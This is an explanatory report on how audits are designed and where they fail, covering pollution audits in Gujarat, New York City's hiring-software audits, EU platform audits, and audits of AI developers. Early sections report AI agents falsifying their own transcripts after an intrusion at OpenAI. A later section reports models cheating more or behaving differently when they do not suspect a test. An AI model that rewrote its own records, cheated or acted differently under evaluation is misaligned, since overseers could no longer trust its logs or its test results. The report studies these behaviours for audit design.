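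OpenAI initially gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. Staff had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators could check this selection because they also had the message board the agents had used to coordinate. They drew 100 messages at random, found that 15 concerned the attack, and looked for the agent that had written each one. They found only three in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

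OpenAI then invited the investigators back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the board. This time they could trace 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in their collection. Nothing suggests that OpenAI had picked the first set to mislead anyone. But without the random sample of messages, three capable investigators could have read all 285 transcripts in that set carefully and still not have known how much was missing.

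The fuller records changed the findings on the third visit, when the investigators worked out the order of events and discovered that some agents had falsified their own transcripts to show a different command from the one they had run. They found this in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases were small experiments and easy to spot, but they weaken the basic assumption that the person or system doing the work can't rewrite the record of it. An auditor of AI agents should compare logs from at least two systems, including one the agents can't access.

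Access to staff also helped the investigators. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth, partly to learn how the company had put the data together. Without those conversations, they might have misjudged what the records covered.

However, the agreed scope excluded the central questions for an audit of OpenAI's safety practices: whether its safeguards worked, how well it had investigated the attack, and whether its planned remedies would help. OpenAI set the dates, and the investigators could not run the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say so, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

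They also had far more text than three people could read, so they gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also run about 5% of the attacking agents. The model made mistakes, including missing a large amount of data for one chart, and they couldn't rule out that it had deceived them.

OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI says outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its main findings. METR had not seen the account before publication and did not check it, so the public explanation of why the safeguards failed comes from OpenAI and advisers it engaged. According to The Decoder, METR has urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigation.

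### What employees can report

Employees know which tests were cancelled and who objected, because they are at the company all year, while an auditor is there for only a few days. California's SB 53 relies heavily on employees. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier draft would have required developers to have a third party audit their compliance with their own safety protocols every year from 2030. The final law has no such requirement.

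The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025) explains that the law bars employers from using a policy or contract to stop staff from disclosing such matters. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of it to the authorities, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. Only those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents are also protected when they report a catastrophic danger and nobody has broken a rule.

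This division leaves means–ends gaps poorly covered. An engineer who sees her company skip a promised test can report a breach. If the company runs the test as promised but she thinks it is useless, there may be no breach to report. The law then protects her only if she belongs to the narrower group and reasonably believes that the danger meets the law's threshold for a catastrophe. Few people could confidently judge whether they meet these conditions before going to the attorney general.

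Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to the board, so directors would find it hard to say later that nobody had told them. If staff trust the channel, it can expose a problem sooner than a yearly audit would.

Contractors have no protection because, according to the California Assembly, legislators removed them from the bill late in the process. This is a serious omission, since LawAI notes that AI companies often use contractors for safety tests. The state's maximum fine for retaliation is $10,000, which is negligible for a large developer. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company more. If she shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove it would have dismissed her anyway.

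Whoever receives a report must also be able to assess it. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* points out that the attorney general's office must be able to understand and test a claim that a model has escaped its developer's control. The office has said it is hiring an AI expert.

### Comparing what companies say with what they produce

Authorities can't audit everyone, so they need a cheap way to choose whom to audit. *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) develops one for listed Chinese companies, using 34,924 annual observations from 2015 to 2024. "AI washing" is the paper's term for a company claiming to have more AI than it does.

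The study counted the AI-related words in each company's annual report and subtracted the number expected for a company with the same number of AI patents, in the same industry and of similar size and finances. For example, if similar companies with five AI patents typically use 40 such words and one uses 120, its excess is 80. The study classified a company as AI washing if its average excess was positive before 2021, when a new national plan made AI a priority.

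Companies with a larger excess were more likely to receive government innovation subsidies, so the talk may have helped them get the money. They were also more likely to be found in violation of regulations later. The excess was not significantly linked to regulators' inquiries at first, but it was linked to inquiries two years later, which suggests that regulators could have used such a measure to investigate sooner. After the plan drew attention to AI, borrowing costs for these companies rose by at least 0.125 percentage points relative to others, removing part of an earlier advantage.

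Xu and colleagues go too far in treating these patterns as confirmation of strategic deception. The violations may not have involved AI, and a company can use AI well without patenting anything. The measure is also relative, so if every company in an industry exaggerated equally, none would stand out. It is good enough for choosing which companies to inspect, but not for punishing one.

An insurance supervisor could compare insurers' written policies on human oversight with how often their claims handlers overrule the AI. If an insurer has a long policy but its handlers almost never overrule the AI, the supervisor would have reason to visit but not to impose a fine, because the AI might be right.

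### Conduct that changes under test

Even measured results can mislead if the product being tested can detect the test. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, then turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The laboratory figures were accurate, just as the insurer's completion records were genuine. Researchers at West Virginia University found the gap between laboratory and road emissions by fitting portable equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads, and American regulators made the deception public in 2015.

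AI models don't need anyone to program such a switch. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, has found that models often suspect they are being evaluated. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI warns that several properties that let people oversee models are weakening.

Suspecting a test doesn't always improve behaviour, however. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen of OpenAI (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but correctly telling it what the test measured improved its results substantially, and a wrong description made them substantially worse. Claims handlers might well respond the same way, opening more files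 if they learn that the auditor is counting opened files.

An auditor can measure how much a model's behaviour depends on recognising a test by running the same task with and without a sign that it is one. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment of this kind, which added one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark. The share of attempts in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's share barely changed. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single artificial task. But a developer that reported only the 7% would give a far too favourable picture, which is why cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, wants companies to publish both how often a model suspects it is being tested and how much that suspicion changes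 its behaviour.

The insurer's software has logged file openings for months, so comparing the weeks before the auditor announced her visit with the weeks after takes almost no extra work. If handlers opened 35% of files in March and 90% once they knew she was coming, the March figure shows how customers' claims were normally handled.

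## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

In most audit markets, the firm under audit chooses and pays the auditor, so auditors with a reputation for leniency can win clients from stricter ones. If the insurer hired its auditor, it will also decide whether to rehire her next year. An auditor who finds that the insurer's handlers open only about a third of the files could keep the client without lying by testing fewer claims, accepting a manager's explanation or describing the problem as a minor point for improvement.

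Price competition makes this worse. A firm that only needs a clean report gains nothing from extra testing, so it will tend to choose the cheapest auditor who can supply that report. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied a market where audit prices had fallen below the cost of doing the work, and they redesigned half of that market (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

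### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have a private audit every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's air and wastewater, and sends a report to the plant and to the state's pollution control board. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably inventing some of the readings.

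The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half, chosen at random, stayed under the old system. For the others, the researchers and the board changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
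3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeated ones, and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Towards the end, the colleges also took readings at plants under the old system, where auditors had no reason to expect a check. Auditors had reported only 7% of these plants as over the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but 59% of the colleges' readings exceeded it. Auditors had put 73% of plants at 75% to 100% of the permitted level, where a figure shows compliance without looking suspiciously good. Only 19% of the colleges' readings fell in that range.

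Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported nearly 85% of readings as within the limit, when the true figure was about 56%. Under the new system, this gap shrank from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

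About six months after the last audit visits, plants under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). The difference was mainly in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. A few extremely high readings at plants under the old system account for some of the difference, but half to two-thirds of it remained when the researchers capped those readings.

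The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. Better audits made detection more likely, and plants cut pollution where detection was likely to bring a penalty. The board threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in under 10% of cases when the plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in more than 70% when pollution was over ten times the limit.

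In both halves of the experiment, about 30% of plants filed no audit report in a given year. Some said the requirement didn't apply to them. The new system made auditors more truthful but didn't get more plants to file reports.

### Which parts of the package can be separated

The experiment applied random assignment and the central fund to the same plants from the start, so it can't show how much either achieved alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that each reform would be weak without the others. An unsupervised auditor with a higher fee could keep the extra money and still invent the readings. Repeated readings would have less effect if plants could go on hiring auditors they knew to be lenient. Random assignment would do little if the fee didn't cover the laboratory tests.

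The bonus for accuracy began only in the second year, which provides some separate evidence on its effect. Reported pollution at the plants under the new system had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started. Nothing similar happened at the other plants. The bonus is a likely explanation, but the researchers didn't randomise it, and something else could have changed between the two years.

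The evidence on repeated readings is weaker. Audit firms whose work had recently been rechecked reported more accurately at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised their work there could be checked too. Higher income alone probably didn't cause the improvement, since firms that earned more under the new system still behaved differently at the plants outside it.

Gujarat then adopted only part of what the experiment had tested. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* says the board issued guidelines in 2015 that require random assignment. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that the board also fixed the fee in advance. The board's leaders had approved having academic experts repeat the auditors' readings, but by 2019 this had still not begun, and officials were examining the audit reports instead. An invented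 reading just under the limit can look normal in a report. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the full package but much weaker evidence for the version Gujarat adopted.

### What made factory auditors find more violations

International brands hire auditors to check whether their suppliers' factories meet rules on wages, safety and child labour. These audits can fail badly. In 2012, weeks after auditors had certified working conditions at a factory in Pakistan, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits.

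*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of almost 6,000 suppliers by one large auditing firm. The audits found an average of 6.5 violations each. The study compared audits of the same supplier over time, so lasting differences between suppliers do not affect the comparison.

| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations found |
|---|---|
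| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| An auditor from an earlier visit returned | 4% fewer |
| The team's best-trained member had seven more courses in audit skills | About one more |
| The team was all women, instead of all men | About 5% more |
| The team was mixed, instead of all men | 7% more |

Experience also helped, though each extra year added less. Graduate degrees made no clear difference. Auditors found slightly more violations on unannounced visits, but this could have been chance.

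Nobody rechecked these factories to establish the true number of violations, so a stricter team might have found more real problems or counted more trivial ones. Returning auditors reported fewer violations, which could partly reflect repairs, although the analysis accounted for how many times the supplier had already been audited. The associations are consistent with effects of conflict of interest and familiarity, but they don't measure accuracy as directly as Gujarat's repeated readings did.

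The 8% is also small next to the effect in Gujarat. One reason may be that buyers nearly always decided who would pay, so an auditing firm that pleased the supplier still risked losing the buyer. *Monitoring the Monitors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014) takes its results as support for rotating auditors and for not letting organisations pay for their own audits. Gujarat's old system already had a rotation rule, but it didn't stop false reports. Rotation keeps an auditor from forming a long friendship with a plant's manager, but the auditor still wants next year's contract.

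### New York City's mandatory audits of hiring software

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* created the first mandatory bias audits of commercial AI tools. An employer may not use an automated tool in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer chooses and pays the auditor, and must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

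The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio. Suppose a tool advances 60 of 200 men (30%) and 36 of 200 women (18%). The ratio for women is 18 divided by 30, or 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Auditors must calculate the ratio for sex, race and combinations of the two, but they don't have to calculate it for age or disability.

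Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes the 0.6 ratio has met the audit duty and can keep using the tool, at least until someone challenges it under another discrimination law. If the employer changes nothing, this is ceremonial compliance, even though the auditor was honest and the figure is correct. Publication could help applicants avoid a biased employer, but only if they see the figure and are able to apply elsewhere.

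Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the city's rules also largely let auditors decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers rent their tools from a vendor, and usually neither they nor their auditors can inspect the vendor's training data.

### Employers that decide whether the law applies

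The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than anything else, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. Two employers could therefore have different duties for the same software because their recruiters weigh the score differently. Each employer decides for itself whether its use of a tool is covered, and *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls this "unfettered discretion".

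For Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Only 11 had published both. When the researchers contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them.

A covered employer that publishes nothing is breaking the law, but an outsider can't tell it from one that has no AI tool or has decided that its tool falls outside the definition. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They could count the employers that had visibly complied but not those that had broken the law, so the 18 out of 391 does not mean that 95% were in breach. The sample also came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, and some employers may have emailed their notices directly to applicants.

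Some employers probably did break the law knowingly. In a companion study, auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered, then declined to publish the audit. Publishing a bad ratio could help a rejected applicant sue, and a lawsuit may cost more than the city's fine of up to $1,500 per violation per day. These employers learned more about their tools without informing the public.

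The published results are suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports the students found were below 0.8, but auditors in the companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Employers may be hiding bad results, although the audited tools could also be better than average.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for these audits and found 116 published by early November 2024. The audits covered about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. The city keeps no public collection, and employers often replaced last year's audit with the new one at the same web address, which makes it hard to see whether a tool has improved.

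Gerchick and colleagues also found that missing data could hide a low ratio. In an invented case, a tool advances 200 of 400 men and 180 of 400 women, which gives a respectable ratio of 0.9. Another 200 applicants do not state their sex, and the tool advances 20 of them. If all 200 are women, the true ratio is 0.67. That is the extreme case, but an auditor who excludes these applicants can't rule it out.

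### The agency that checked the audits

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In a review published in December 2025, the State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective".

The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same 32 companies where the department had found one problem, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

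Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain that all 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published an audit. The possible violations concerned matters such as the quality of the audit and the independence of the auditor. The review therefore found weaknesses in published audits but could not show how many covered employers had published nothing, which is the open non-compliance that Wright and colleagues were unable to count.

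The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. But a low number of complaints is poor evidence of compliance, because most test calls were misrouted and applicants rarely know that a tool rejected them. Still, the Comptroller's auditors identified only possible violations, which the department would have to investigate to confirm.

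Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells audit services, report that the department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office, track whether employers renew their audits, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It did not agree to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or fully investigate all the possible violations the Comptroller had found.

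City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools affect employees. Better information could lead to a better law, but the study doesn't require employers to publish audits or stop using biased tools. The department could make more difference by keeping its promises. The Comptroller could check whether it has by re-examining a new batch of its reviews, including reviews of some employers that have published nothing.

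Illinois has taken a more direct approach. Since January 2026, its human rights law has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required notice, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). An Illinois employer can't defend against a discrimination claim merely by showing that it published a ratio, though the applicant still has to find evidence.

Local Law 144 changed some employers' conduct. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some stopped using AI hiring tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used the tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Whether applicants benefited depends on how biased the human recruiters are, and the law doesn't require anyone to audit those recruiters.

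### Yearly audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires a much broader audit. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must have an outside auditor check each year whether they meet the law's duties, including those on illegal content, advertising and risks to society. The European Commission decides which services are large enough, so a platform can't decide for itself that it is exempt. This removes the ambiguity that made missing audits in New York hard to interpret.

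The platform chooses and pays the auditor. Many platforms hired large accounting firms such as Deloitte, EY and KPMG. The Act bars auditors from charging a fee that depends on the result, from selling the platform other services related to the audited matters in the year before or after the audit, and from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row. These rules limit the most obvious conflicts of interest, but after its first audit an auditor may still want to please the platform, which could rehire it for nine more years.

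The first public reports, which appeared in late 2024, generally found that platforms complied with most of the duties tested and failed some. A platform that receives a negative finding must explain within a month how it will fix the problem or why it won't. The public can read both the audit report and the platform's response, with confidential parts removed.

Critics object that platforms influence the audit standard as well as the choice of auditor. The Act often requires something to be "reasonable" or "effective" without specifying how to measure it, and the platform supplies the benchmarks for judging its own compliance. An auditor can challenge these benchmarks but has few agreed alternatives. Such an audit may establish that a platform followed its risk assessment procedure without detecting that the procedure overlooked the important risks, a problem known as a means–ends gap.

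The auditors' defenders can argue that a new law has no settled standards in its first year, and that auditors who report failures publicly aren't simply approving whatever they review. The Commission also isn't bound by an auditor's conclusion. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million after its own investigation into X's paid blue check marks, advertising archive and researchers' access to data.

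Outside researchers could provide another check, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. But Burnat and Davidson report that restrictions on data access at X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta have blocked the independent verification that transparency rules rely on.

| Audit system | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who rechecks the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Almost nobody |
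| Gujarat, experiment | The researchers, at random | A central fund | Engineering colleges, for a random 20% of readings |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | The employer | The employer | The city, mostly after a complaint |
| EU, Digital Services Act | The platform | The platform | The Commission, when it investigates |

### Proposals for auditing AI developers

California's lawmakers dropped mandatory outside audits from SB 53, but others have continued to propose them. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and colleagues proposed audits in which outside experts would check developers' safety and security claims with secure access to non-public information. The four proposed levels of assurance range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checks designed to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

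Assurance levels would make it clearer what an audit had covered. METR's investigation at OpenAI, for example, didn't cover whether the company's safeguards worked, but a reader who sees only "independent investigation" might assume it did. Burnat and Davidson note that companies can negotiate which data and measures an auditor uses and whether it can publish. But stating a level of assurance doesn't remove the conflict of interest if the developer can still replace an auditor who gives it a low grade.

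As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given the developers of certified models some protection against lawsuits. Protection from a large lawsuit is worth far more to a developer than a clean pollution report was to a textile plant. If developers could choose among several certifiers, they would have a strong reason to pick the most lenient, and the attorney general would have to supervise the certifiers closely to prevent this.

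Some of Gujarat's reforms could work for AI developers. A public body could assign the auditors and pay them from a levy on the industry. A second team could repeat a random sample of the tests on the same saved version of the model. If the first team reported that the model failed every hacking task and the second team got it to complete a third of them, the public body would know the first audit was faulty.

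Other parts would transfer less well. A second laboratory can reproduce a pollution reading and compare it with a legal limit, but two honest experts may disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. Paying auditors a bonus for agreeing with a second team would encourage them to guess what that team will say, so paying for accuracy makes sense only for tests with repeatable results. Even then, a regulator has to act on the results, as Gujarat's board did with its dirtiest plants.

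### The costs of independence

Random assignment needs enough qualified auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 participating audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second, as well as engineering colleges that could check them. Only a few organisations can test the most advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, and many of their staff have worked for, or may later join, the companies they examine. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models excuses a developer from outside evaluation if it has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. This is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives a reluctant developer a reason not to search hard.

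Training could enlarge the pool of auditors. Judging by the factory study, a regulator might get more from teaching people to audit than from requiring a doctorate in machine learning. Auditors also need time to learn how a particular developer works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for longer than a year where this takes a lot of effort. But the longer auditors stay, the greater the risk that familiarity makes them lenient.

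AI developers can use secrecy as an excuse, but they also have real reasons for it. An auditor may need to see model weights, unreleased products or methods for getting past safeguards, all of which could do damage if they leaked. The developer could have her work on its own premises and computers, but then it controls the equipment and can watch what she examines. Requiring full publication could lead developers to hide their audits, as some New York employers seem to have done because the results could be used against them. A developer might accept an audit more readily if the detailed findings went to an authority and the public got a summary, though the authority would need enough staff to read the findings.

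Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the Gujarat reforms cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth about $7,300, mostly to people who no longer had to live with the pollution, but they warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions. If an AI audit cost €100,000, it would be a minor expense for a developer with billions in revenue, but a start-up with ten employees might have to forgo hiring an engineer. A levy that rises with revenue would spread the burden more fairly than a flat fee.

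Small firms can also share an audit. New York City allows this for employers that use the same vendor's tool, as long as each contributes its own data. Pooling the data makes the audit cheaper and the statistics more reliable, but a good average can hide one employer's poor results. If several insurers shared an audit of the same claims system, they could learn how often it wrongly recommends refusal, but each would still have to test whether its own handlers notice those errors.
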